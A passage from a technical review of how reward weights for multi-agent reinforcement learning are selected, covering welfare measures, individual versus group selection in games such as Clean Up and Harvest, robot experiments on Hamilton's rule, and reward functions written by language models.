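The worst agent's fitness is the natural choice when falling below some level would be a disaster for any agent. It does not count losses to the other agents, and selecting by it would rule out a change that took one apple from the poorest agent and gave each of the others a hundred. It can also give a search no basis for choosing between settings. In Clean Up with five agents, settings that gathered 1,512, 1,530 and 1,710 apples all left the poorest agent with 0.

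A loss that falls on everyone equally does not show up in a measure of evenness, so evenness is unsafe as the only target. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes scores equal to the mean minus a penalty for dispersion. If the penalty is k times the standard deviation, setting E in the four-agent example scores higher than setting C when k is below about 1.3. When k is above 5, setting D, in which everyone has 3 meals, scores highest.

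Nash welfare accounts for both how much the agents produce and how evenly it is distributed, but it treats equal proportional changes as equal. If one agent drops from 100 apples to 50 and another rises from 10 to 20, Nash welfare stays the same, even though the pair has lost 40 apples. It can hide much larger losses when returns are zero or negative, depending on how those values are handled.

None of the five measures shows which agent lost. If agent 1 falls from 10 meals to 4 while agent 2 rises from 4 to 10, every score stays the same. To find individual losses, a designer has to compare the agents with a reference group, such as the same number of agents each trained only on its own points. If the roles are interchangeable, the designer can compare agents by rank, starting with the poorest in each group. In Clean Up, a group of seven selfish agents earned 70, 60, 51, 49, 47, 31 and 5.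 In the group that gathered 2,609 apples, the two cleaners earned 31 and 5 less than their selfish counterparts, while the other five agents each earned between 354 and 498 more.

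## Selecting weights by each agent's own fitness

The searches described so far gave a group one setting at a time and scored the group. A designer can instead give each agent its own weights and let the agents compete. Weights that help the agent that has them then spread, regardless of their effect on the others. Because the agents have different weights, each agent's score depends partly on the weights of the others.

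### Generations, or continuous birth and death

With scheduled generations, the procedure runs like this:

1. The program creates a population and draws each agent's weights at random.
2. The agents meet, in pairs or in a shared world, and each learns from the reward that its own weights define.
3. At the end of the lifetime, the program computes each agent's individual fitness.
4. It fills the next generation with copies of the weights, giving high scorers more copies than low scorers, and adds a small random change (a mutation) to each copy.
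5. The new agents start untrained, and the program returns to step 2.

Step 4 compares the agents with each other, so an agent can get ahead by scoring more or by making its rivals score less. This matters in small populations. Suppose N agents play the effort game in random pairs. Raising one's own weight a costs a/2 per unit and gives the partner 1/2, which raises the average score of the N − 1 rivals by 1/(2(N − 1)). An agent's lead over its rivals is therefore greatest at

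a = −1/(N − 1)

With 30 agents, this weight is about −0.03, close to the selfish weight of 0 that a very large population would reach. With two agents, it is −1, so neither makes any effort and both end up with a fitness of 0.

In the alternative, each agent has a store of energy that rises when it eats and falls as it lives and moves. The more energy it has, the more likely it is to produce a child and the less likely it is to die. An agent's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves. There is no schedule and no explicit score. The population size can change and can fall to zero.

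Some programs also copy the parent's policy. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) compares this kind of transfer to death and birth, with a better-adapted offspring replacing a poor performer. Copying the policy saves a lot of training, but a set of weights may then be selected for behaviour that an ancestor learned under different weights.

### Rewards for cooperating in a repeated game

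Dridi and Akçay studied scheduled generations in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with random pairs that stayed together for a whole lifetime. An agent keeps a value V for each of its two actions. After every round it updates the value of the action it took:

new V = old V + g × u

Here u is the inherited reward for that round's outcome, and g is a learning rate that shrinks as the game goes on, which gives the early rounds the most influence. The agent then cooperates with probability

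e^(yV(C)) / (e^(yV(C)) + e^(yV(D)))

where y controls how strongly it prefers the action with the higher value. With y = 2, which the simulations used, an agent that values cooperation 0.5 above defection cooperates 73 per cent of the time.

Under this rule, a positive reward makes the agent repeat an action and a negative reward pushes it towards the other action. A pair can therefore settle on a single outcome only if both agents get a positive reward from it. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change what these agents learn by turning a negative reward positive.

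Dridi and Akçay first compared four patterns of reward:

| Type | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regarding | + | + | − | − |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |

The Realistic type has the same signs as the true payoffs. It can always invade a Selfish population. A Realistic newcomer learns to defect against Selfish agents, so it does no worse than they do, and when two newcomers meet they sometimes learn to cooperate.

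Each of the other three types can invade a population of Other-regarding agents, which keep cooperating with defectors. Other-regarding agents can persist only alongside Realistic ones, and the payoffs show why this is difficult. Let q be the probability that two Realistic agents end up cooperating, and Q the probability that a Realistic and an Other-regarding agent do. Among Realistic agents, an Other-regarding newcomer earns Qb − c on average, while the residents earn q(b − c). The newcomer does better only if

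b(Q − q) > c(1 − q)

If q is 0.5 and Q is 0.75, the benefit of cooperation must be more than twice its cost. If Realistic agents cooperate no more often with Other-regarding partners than with each other, no benefit is large enough.

In simulations with a population of 2,000, all four rewards could evolve between −10 and 10. When b was only a little larger than c, the most common pattern had a positive reward for every outcome except cooperating alone. As the benefit grew, other patterns that rewarded mutual cooperation became more common, including one that rewarded only that outcome, and agents cooperated more. But the population still spent 15 to 20 per cent of the time with Selfish rewards at every benefit-to-cost ratio, and at high ratios Selfish was the most common single pattern.

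Results were similar for games of 50 and 150 rounds, but with ten rounds Selfish was the most common pattern at every ratio. A Selfish agent only has to learn to defect, which it does quickly. Conditional cooperators need time to find out what kind of partner they have, and in ten rounds they often failed to stop cooperating with a Selfish one.

A second set of simulations used a formula closer to a weighted sum of features. If π₁ is the agent's own payoff and π₂ its partner's, the reward was

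π₁ + απ₂ + β(π₁ + c + k)(π₂ + c + k) + δ|π₁ − π₂|

where k is a constant and the weights α, β and δ evolved between −1 and 1. The weight α plays the same part as λ in the effort game. Its average was negative at every ratio, although it moved towards zero as the benefit of cooperating grew. The average of δ was also negative, so agents disliked unequal payoffs. Only β became positive. It stayed near 0 until the benefit passed a threshold and then jumped to about 0.5. Individual selection thus produced concern for the partner in the form of a product, which is largest when both agents do well, but not as a simple bonus for the partner's success.

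Even this did not make mutual cooperation more common. Mutual defection became rarer, but outcomes where one agent cooperated and the other defected took its place. For example, with b = 5, c = 1, k = 2, β = 0.5 and the other two weights at zero, the rewards are 28.5 for mutual cooperation, 13 for defecting alone, 7 for cooperating alone and 4.5 for mutual defection. All four rewards are positive, so a pair can get stuck in any of these outcomes, including the one where only one agent cooperates.

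### Prey and predators

Dridi and Akçay's agents had two actions and a fixed partner. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) used a physical simulation with continuous birth and death, in which round agents pushed themselves around a walled field looking for food. The reward had two features, food eaten and the force of the agent's movements. A child received 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of the parent's reward weights, but had to learn to move and eat from scratch.

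The simulation began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs the weight on food became positive for nearly every agent and exceeded 4 for most, within limits of ±10. The weight on movement became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. A negative weight makes sense because moving uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggested that a positive one gets newborns exploring before they have found any food. When the same amount of food grew in a smaller field, the weights hardly evolved, probably because agents could survive with almost any reward.

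Their next study added other agents to the reward. In Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, up to 450 prey ate food and up to 50 predators ate prey. Both species learned from

r = w₁ × (items eaten) + 0.01 w₂ × (force of movement) + 0.1 w₃ × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1 w₄ × (closeness of nearest predator)

Closeness is 1 at contact and 0 when nothing is in range. A prey agent with w₃ = −30 therefore loses 3 points of reward at every step in which it touches another prey. All four weights started near zero and could evolve between −100 and 100. A predator gained 60 per cent of the energy of any prey it caught. Prey needed about 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce and predators about 240 to 260, so ten million steps produced around 500 generations of prey but about 50 of predators.

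In most runs the prey's weight on other prey became positive, which drew them into groups. Their weight on predators was mostly negative in three runs, which resembles fear, and mostly positive in the other two, where they were also strongly attracted to other prey. Predators nearly always evolved a positive weight on seeing other predators, perhaps because following one can lead to a place with more prey.

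In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps, which an average over the whole population would have hidden. One lineage had a mostly positive weight on predators and lived in larger groups. The other avoided company and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for millions of steps, and the solitary lineage became the larger one between eight and nine million steps.

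Changing the surroundings changed the weights:

| Change | Prey's weight on the danger | Prey's weight on other prey |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with larger mouths | More negative | Higher |
| Less food | Little change | Negative in more agents |
| More food | Mostly positive | Negative in fewer agents |
| Stationary pitfalls instead of predators | Positive in all five runs | Negative in all five runs |

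Pitfalls took 10 units of energy from an agent but did not always kill it. Food tended to cluster around them, so approaching one could be worth the risk. Without predators, staying near other agents offered no protection, and those agents were only competitors for food.

Mutation alone could account for some of the differences between runs. Each birth added random noise with a scale of 0.4 to each weight, with occasional large jumps. By a rough calculation, a weight with no effect on survival would typically drift about 20 units from zero in 500 generations. A weight's size in a single run is therefore weak evidence of selection, as is a sign that differs between runs. A sign shared by all five runs is better evidence, since it would occur by chance only once in 16 times. The shift with mouth size also suggests selection.

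The feature for other prey records only how near the closest one is, so a positive weight on it does not mean that the prey cared how the others fared. An agent in a group may be harder to catch. Kinship could also have contributed. In the 2024 simulation, children appeared close to their parents, and if the later simulation kept this rule, neighbours would often have been relatives with similar weights. Scattering newborns at random would show how much of the attraction depended on having relatives nearby.

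Populations could still collapse under individual selection. In one run, large-mouthed predators evolved high weights on eating and on seeing prey, the number of prey suddenly fell, and the predators died out. In the surviving runs with large mouths, the predators' weight on eating was often negative, which Kanagawa and Doya suggested may have kept hunting at a sustainable level. They left out the runs that ended in extinction, including eight of the 13 runs with the most food. Discarding failed populations is a form of selection between groups, so the published weights may look more restrained than those that individual selection alone produces.

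### When fitness means winning

Teammates win or lose together, so individual selection can reward an agent for its teammates' success without any conflict between them. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams of two try to steal each other's flag. A win or loss after five minutes gives very little information about which of 4,500 actions helped, and agents that learned only from the final result learned nothing. Each agent therefore had its own reward weights for 13 events, three of which were its teammate capturing, picking up or returning a flag.

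Each training game drew four different agents of similar skill and split them into teams at random. The program used the results to rate each agent, treating a team's rating as the sum of its members' ratings. At intervals it compared two agents from the population by estimating the chance that two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the stronger agent's chance reached the threshold of 70 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 points between the two agents' ratings, the weaker agent copied its policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied weight then had a 5 per cent chance of being raised or lowered by 20 per cent.

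Early in training, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag doubled. Evolved weights worked better than fixed ones. On a version of the game with no opponents, pairs of agents trained on the game's standard points collected 14 flags per match, while pairs with the same network and evolved weights collected 23.

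This does not show that selection made the weights on teammates' successes positive. Jaderberg and colleagues started those weights as positive, and a change of 20 per cent can shrink a positive weight but never make it negative. None of the three weights they plotted over time was for a teammate event.

The two teams' interests are exactly opposed. If a draw counts as half a win, the population's average win rate is always 0.5, whatever weights the agents have, so a designer could not use it to choose weights. Measuring skill requires outside opponents, and the trained agents won more often than strong human players.

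*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) compared reward signals for one paddle in Pong, a simple game of table tennis, using three separate measures of fitness: winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play. Each signal assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions (behind the opponent, between the paddles or behind the paddle being trained), which made eight possible signals. After every million steps of training, the program tested each surviving signal for 100,000 steps and dropped the worst one for each measure. It added new signals until it had tried all eight.

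The table shows the average test results for the three signals the search chose and one it rejected. The digits give the rewards for the three positions in the order above.

| Signal | Result of the search | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Chosen for winning | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 000 | Chosen for losing | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| 110 | Chosen for long rallies | 180 | 370 | 187 |
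| 010 | Rejected for long rallies | 86 | 466 | 187 |

Muszyński and colleagues described long rallies as cooperation and noted that few designers would have chosen 110 to encourage them, since 110 also rewards beating the opponent. But the choice depended on when the search stopped. 110 led 010 by 253 steps per point to 181 after eight million steps, but trailed 223 to 229 after nine million.

Only one paddle was learning, and the designers chose the goals, so cooperation here did not have to survive competition from selfish agents. In a world with birth and death, a signal that produced long rallies would spread only if long rallies helped the paddle reproduce.

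### Selfish learners who keep changing partners

A population can sometimes reach its best result without any social weights. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, studied 1,000 players who cared only about their own payoffs. Each player changed its strategy as it learned, but its reward function stayed the same, and no player copied another.

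A strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In each encounter, two players played about 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator 0. After the encounter, each player adjusted its probabilities slightly in the direction that would have raised its own payoff against that partner.

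Players who always met the same partner ended up with an average payoff only slightly above 1. When the program drew new partners at random before each encounter, the average eventually reached 3, the highest possible. McAvoy and colleagues call this "flexible partner choice", although the players did not choose whom they met.

At first, most of the randomly paired players drifted towards constant defection too. A few kept strategies close to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. A selfish learner earns more by cooperating with such a player. Once defection was widespread, these reciprocators also gained by becoming a little more forgiving, and cooperation spread through the population. In stable pairs, a player whose partner always defected never met anyone else, so it had no incentive to cooperate.

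The same process worked in a version where the best plan was to take turns defecting. If a lone defector gets 9, a lone cooperator loses 1 and two cooperators get 3 each, two players who alternate average 4 each. Most fixed pairs still ended up defecting, while a large, mixed population learned to alternate.

Changing partners doesn't help in every game. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to coordinate, but they prefer different ways of doing it. Fixed pairs quickly settled on an arrangement that favoured one player and came close to the best average payoff. Players with changing partners had trouble settling on one, because an arrangement that worked with one partner could fail with the next. The starting strategies also mattered. If everyone began by always defecting, they kept defecting however much they changed partners.

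If a selfish population does badly, the designer should therefore try changing how the agents meet, as well as what they are rewarded for. However, each of these brief encounters lasted 10,000 rounds, long enough for agents to benefit from reciprocity. In Clean Up, an agent that refuses to clean harms everyone at once, and the others cannot easily withhold clean water from that agent alone.

### When individual selection keeps social weights

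Social weights can survive individual selection when other agents respond to them in a way that benefits the agent that has them. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found that selfish learning was unstable in most of the classical two-player repeated games. When selection acted on long-run payoffs, it favoured learning rules that took account of others' payoffs.

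Resenting a disadvantage can bring similar benefits. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* reports that, in a model of public goods games with punishment, a dislike of being behind always invaded and eventually dominated purely selfish preferences. This dislike probably helps through deterrence, as fines do in Harvest.

In other cases, a weight spreads because the feature itself indicates something useful to the agent, as company did for the prey. Such a weight can reverse when circumstances change. Prey that evolved among pitfalls avoided each other, so social weights may not remain useful if a designer moves agents into a world with different dangers.

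Assortment can also preserve a positive weight on others, because some of the benefit then reaches agents with the same weights. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes building a weight on genetically similar agents into the reward. In one version, an agent gets +1 for every birth and −1 for every death, each multiplied by its genetic similarity to the agent that was born or died. The designer therefore sets the weight on each relative, which Kanagawa and Doya's simulations left to selection.

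When helping others lowers an agent's own fitness, a weight on their success tends to disappear unless other agents respond to it, it also brings the agent a direct benefit, or agents with similar weights interact more often (assortment). *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes the same tendency in natural selection and reinforcement learning, which both move from cooperation to defection without additional mechanisms. Wang and colleagues saw this in Clean Up, where reward networks selected on each agent's own score failed to sustain cooperation.

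## Selecting weights by the group's fitness

In another version of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues scored each reward network by the total return of the group that used it, and the agents did learn to clean the river. Their study is the most direct comparison of the two aims because it kept the games, the learning algorithm and the form of the reward the same. It changed only which agents carried a reward network and whose return decided whether it survived.

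### Two populations evolving side by side

The group-selected version had two populations. One contained 50 policies, and the other contained reward networks. A reward network took in five numbers, the fading totals of all five players' recent points, with the agent's own total always first. The totals faded by a factor of 0.975 per step, so an apple lost half its influence after about 27 steps. The network turned the five totals into a bonus, u:

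u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f is the list of five totals, w₁ and w₂ each contain five weights, and the other four letters are single numbers. Evolution therefore had 14 numbers to adjust. The procedure ran like this, with 500 games in parallel:

1. The program drew five policies and one reward network at random. All five players used that network.
2. The players played for 1,000 steps. Each policy learned from its own player's points plus u.
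3. Each policy's score for the episode was its own player's points, meaning apples minus the cost of fines. The reward network's score was the sum of all five players' points.
4. The program added each score to a running average, in which the newest episode counted for 0.1 per cent.
5. Once a policy or reward network had been in use for 4 million steps, it could be replaced by a copy of a better one from its own population. Mutation sometimes moved a copied reward parameter up or down by 0.1.

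Mutation added or subtracted a fixed amount, so a weight could change sign, which was impossible in the Capture the Flag experiment. The policies still competed on their own points. A policy that ate while others cleaned would score well and get copied, so the reward networks had to produce cooperation despite this pressure.

### Results with and without group selection

Wang and colleagues compared this with versions in which each agent either had its own reward network or had none. In the versions with individual networks, each network stayed with its agent's policy, and the program selected both on that agent's return.

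They also tried two ways of forming groups. Random matching drew any five agents. Assortative matching ranked the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped agents of similar rank. In Clean Up, the ranking used the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's return fell below the group's average.

| Reward network | Selected on | Matching | Group return in Clean Up | Group return in Harvest |
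|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | – | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Own return | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Own return | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Group return | Random | Very high | Very high |

The shared networks did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had tuned by hand. Later work has also found that agents fail when they learn only from their own points. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that methods relying heavily on individual reward failed to learn in a four-agent version of Clean Up.

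Assortative matching did not help agents without a reward network, probably because an agent that cleans gets better partners in its next episode, while its learning algorithm only counts rewards within the current one. A reward network can reward cleaning immediately, and matching then protects the agents that clean from those that don't.

Matching of this kind is hard to use outside a simulation, because somebody has to measure cooperation honestly. The measure for Harvest was also crude, since an agent that was bad at finding apples would have counted as cooperative.

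The results also have a statistical weakness. The error bands show how much agents varied within a population, where they copy one another, but not how much the outcome would vary if the whole evolutionary run were repeated.

### The networks that evolved

The best reward networks differed between the two games. In Clean Up, one of the two output weights, v₂, ended close to zero, which effectively left the network with a single unit. The first-layer weights were mostly positive, so the bonus depended on a weighted sum of everyone's recent points. Wang and colleagues concluded that in Clean Up it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding.

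In Harvest, v₁ and v₂ were both large and had opposite signs. Two units like this can produce a bonus that rises and then falls. Suppose both units respond to the same weighted sum F, with v₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, v₂ = −2 and b₂ = −10:

| Recent eating by the group, F | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, u | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

This bonus would reward an agent when its group eats, but not when the group eats too fast. A single weight on the others' average cannot do this because it always rewards more eating. The numbers are made up, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that Harvest needed a more complex reward to stop agents from overexploiting the apples.

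The sizes of the individual first-layer weights mean little. The program drew co-players at random, so the second player in the list was a different agent in every episode, and there was no selection pressure to weight that position differently from the third or fourth.

Group selection did not take equality into account, but in Harvest, agents with shared networks earned very equal returns. They also fined each other less than agents with individual networks did, which accounts for part of the difference in returns. In Clean Up, agents fined each other much less often, and equality was lower and less stable even when the group did well. This pattern fits the split into eaters and cleaners that Mohamed and colleagues later measured.

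Wang and colleagues also tried networks that took each player's expected future points as input instead of its recent ones. With shared networks, these agents did better than agents without a reward network, but they were less stable than the others and fined each other more in Harvest. The expected values come from the agents' own estimates, which are poor early in training, so the bonus is misleading while the agents are forming their habits.

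### Sharing the network or scoring the group

In the shared condition, all five players used the same network, and the network's score was the group's return. The individual condition differed in both respects, so the experiment cannot show which difference produced the cooperation.

The effort game suggests that either shared weights or selection on the pair's total would have been enough. A search over shared weights ends at λ = 1 even if it scores only one agent. If the agents have different weights but selection uses the pair's total, a small rise in one agent's weight changes the score at the rate fₐ + f_b, so the search also ends at λ = 1. The search ends at λ = 0 only when the agents have different weights and are scored individually.

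Two more versions of the experiment would distinguish between the explanations. In one, the five players would share a network, scored by the return of one player chosen at random before the episode. In the other, each player would have its own network, scored by the group's return.

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested all four combinations with simulated robots. Teams of ten pushed tokens to one wall of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but a large one needed at least two. A small token earned 1 point for the robot that delivered it. A large token earned 1 point for every robot in the team, whether or not it had helped, so a robot could earn the most by leaving the large tokens to others. For each combination, the researchers evolved 100 teams over 300 generations and repeated the experiment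 20 times.

| Members of a team | Selected on | λ in the effort game | Tokens the robots favoured | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Own score | 0 | Small | Lower |
| Different | Team total | 1 | Large | Lower |
| Identical | Own score | 1 | Large | Higher |
| Identical | Team total | 1 | Large | Higher |

The robots' choice of tokens matches the algebra. Among identical robots, selecting by team scores instead of individual scores made no measurable difference. Waibel and colleagues gave each robot or team a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score, so a team's chance was the sum of its members' chances. They also found no difference when only the best 30 per cent could reproduce.

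These robots inherited a fixed controller and did not learn, so selection acted on their behaviour rather than on reward weights. Even so, the result suggests that sharing a network would have been enough for Wang and colleagues' agents to cooperate. Their assortative groups support this, because agents in those groups cooperated even though selection used only individual returns. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help at a high rate, while robots paired at random helped less often than they would have by accident.

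Identical teams may also do well because their members can coordinate more easily. In a task with only large tokens, every robot in a team got the same score, so their interests didn't conflict, yet the best identical teams scored up to 70 per cent more than mixed ones. Waibel and colleagues suggested that this was because a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners instead of with copies of itself. This advantage was probably smaller for Wang and colleagues' agents, which had different policies even when they shared a reward network.

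A third difference was that each individual network always stayed with the same policy, while the shared networks formed a separate population and had to work with whatever policies they were paired with. This could have produced better networks regardless of how the program scored them. To test this possibility, a designer could randomly assign each player a different network in every episode and score the network on that player's return. If the agents still failed to clean the river, separating the two populations would not explain the gain.

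### Weighting others by genetic similarity

Between a group of strangers and a group of clones there are groups of relatives, and their rewards can lie between the two aims. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* gives each agent a genotype, a list of genes written as numbers. The similarity h between two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match. Agent i then learns from

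rᵢ + the sum over all other agents j of h(i, j) · rⱼ

This is the altruism weight λ from the effort game, but with a separate value for each pair.

The paper's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between agents with the genotypes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0]. They match at three of four positions, so h = 3/4. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's reward with h = 3/4 |
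|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | −1 | 2.25 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this reward, the agent gets 1.25 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does. In general, an agent prefers to cooperate when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

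One experiment tested whether learners would find this behaviour. It used 64 agents with six genes each and two variants per gene, so every possible genotype appeared once. Each agent could recognise its opponents and learn a separate habit for each, but it could not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above c/b and to defect against the rest. If the benefit were 2.5 times the cost, for example, an agent would cooperate with the 41 of the other 63 agents that shared at least three of its six genes. With ordinary rewards, all the agents defected.

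In the other experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so each had to treat all its neighbours the same way. There were eight communities of eight agents, with one genotype per community and an average of nine links per agent. Cooperation was more common when the benefit was large and when few links ran between communities. Calculating an agent's average similarity to its neighbours explains this. The similarity is 0.49 if links between communities are as likely as links within them, and cooperation is then worthwhile when the benefit is about twice the cost. If links between communities are only a tenth as likely, the similarity rises to 0.75 and a benefit of 1.34 times the cost is enough.

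Because the formula depends on the similarity between each pair of agents, it can produce alliances that don't divide into teams. The paper describes three types of agent. Type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with B and with C, but B and C share only 20 per cent. If food is so scarce that helping is worthwhile only between agents that share more than 50 per cent of their genes, B and C will fight while A stays on good terms with both. The paper suggests that A might learn to mediate, or might side with one against the other.

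The agents in these experiments did not evolve, so the results show that learners respond to the reward, not that selection would preserve it. Selection would probably favor a smaller weight on others' payoffs. With two equally common variants per gene, two agents picked at random match at half their genes, so the formula gives a stranger's payoff a weight of one half. Relatedness measured by assortment is 0 for strangers and 1/2 for a pair with h = 3/4. If cooperating gives the partner 1.6 and takes 1 from the cooperator, this pair will learn to cooperate, because 0.75 × 1.6 is more than 1. But 0.5 × 1.6 is less than 1, so agents with a smaller weight on their partners' payoffs would do better and spread.

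In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) found that the altruism evolved by simulated foraging robots depended on how closely related the robots were. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, related robots evolved to push large tokens at their own expense, and the switch occurred where Hamilton's rule predicted.

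Even a designer who only wants a high collective return might prefer partly similar agents over clones, because Guo and colleagues' agents did better in Clean Up with a weight of 0.5 on each other's rewards than with a weight of 1.

### The cost of judging weights by the group

Group selection produces fewer scores per game. Wang and colleagues ran 500 games at once with five players in each. If each of 50 agents has its own network and its own score, a round of games produces 2,500 scores, or about 50 per network. If the players in a game share a network and receive only a total score, a round produces 500 scores, or about ten for each of 50 networks.

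Each of those ten scores is more reliable, however, because it averages out the luck of five players. If the players' luck were independent, ten group scores would carry as much information as 50 individual ones. But players in the same game have good or bad luck together, so group selection loses some information. For example, they all have bad luck when nobody happens to clean the river early on.

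Using teams of identical agents can also reduce the number of candidates that a search tries. In Waibel and colleagues' experiment, 100 mixed teams of ten contained 1,000 different genomes, while 100 identical-agent teams contained only 100. Mixed teams selected on individual scores did best in a task that had only small tokens and required no cooperation. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and the same number of tests per genome. Scoring agents individually is therefore a more efficient way to search when they barely affect each other.

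Scoring a mixed team by its total has a worse problem, because a good genome can end up in a bad team and a bad one in a good team. This combination came last in the task with small tokens. If each of ten robots adds an independent amount to the team's total, one robot's genome explains only a tenth of the variation between teams. The genome would have to be tested with nine different sets of teammates to explain half the variation in its average score. Waibel and colleagues tested each team ten times with the same members, which evened out the starting positions but not the quality of the teammates.

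Wang and colleagues avoided much of this noise by giving all five players the same reward network and drawing new policies for every episode. They still needed a running average of fitness over roughly a thousand episodes, because a reward network could score well just because it was paired with good policies.

### Reward functions written by language models

When judging each candidate takes this much computation, it helps to start with good ones. Since 2025, several researchers have had large language models write the candidates as code. The outer loop then trains agents with each program, scores the group and gives the model the results before it writes the next batch.

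Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, asked a model for rewards of the form

αᵢ · (score for the agent's own behaviour) + (1 − αᵢ) · (score for the team)

The model also wrote code that added useful quantities to each agent's observations, such as its distance to a target. The agents had to spread out and cover a set of landmarks, and the search kept the programs whose teams performed best. With one learning algorithm, the share of landmarks covered rose from 0.24 to 0.75. The new rewards account for only part of this gain. When the researchers used the model's rewards without the extra observations or the repeated rounds of selection, coverage improved by a third with that algorithm and got worse with another.

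In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) changed only the reward. Two agents cooked soup in Overcooked, a kitchen game, and the team scored 20 points for each soup delivered. A language model wrote programs that gave each agent bonuses for intermediate steps. In each of two generations, it wrote four programs for each kitchen layout, and the search ranked them by the team's points from deliveries. The bonuses did not count towards this score, so a program could not rank highly by giving large bonuses for useless actions.

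| Kitchen layout | Soups per episode, delivery reward only | Best program, generation 1 | Best program, generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The search tried only eight candidates per layout, far fewer than a typical grid search, and the gains were large. But the baseline was easy to beat because its agents got no reward until a soup was delivered. Almost any sensible bonus for the earlier steps would have helped them. Urgun and Gungor did not compare the programs with bonuses written by a person. They reported the spread between test episodes, which does not measure how much the results would change if the agents were trained again.

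In both studies the agents were on the same side, so the search had to overcome only rare rewards and poor coordination, not the conflict of interests that makes Clean Up hard.

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, used language models to write the agents' behaviour in Clean Up instead of their rewards. A model wrote one program that controlled all ten agents, then revised it three times based on the results. In this version of Clean Up, an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the mean return, its groups earned 1.79 points per step. When it also received measures such as equality and how late in the episode agents were still eating, they earned 2.75.

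Gallego's explanation applies equally to a search over rewards. A low return in Clean Up can mean that too few or too many agents are cleaning, and the return alone doesn't show which. If too few clean, the apples run out early. If too many clean, they do the work while others eat, and equality falls. Urgun and Gungor followed a similar principle. They told their model how evenly the bonuses were divided and how closely the two agents' actions were linked, but selected programs only by the team's score.

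The choice of group score still determines who does the cleaning. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a coding agent rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions given to the model that wrote the policies. The coding agent's goal was to raise either the total return or the return of the worst-off agent. The table gives the averages of two runs for each goal.

| Model writing the policies | Goal | Points per step | Equality (1 = equal) | Worst-off agent's return |
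|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

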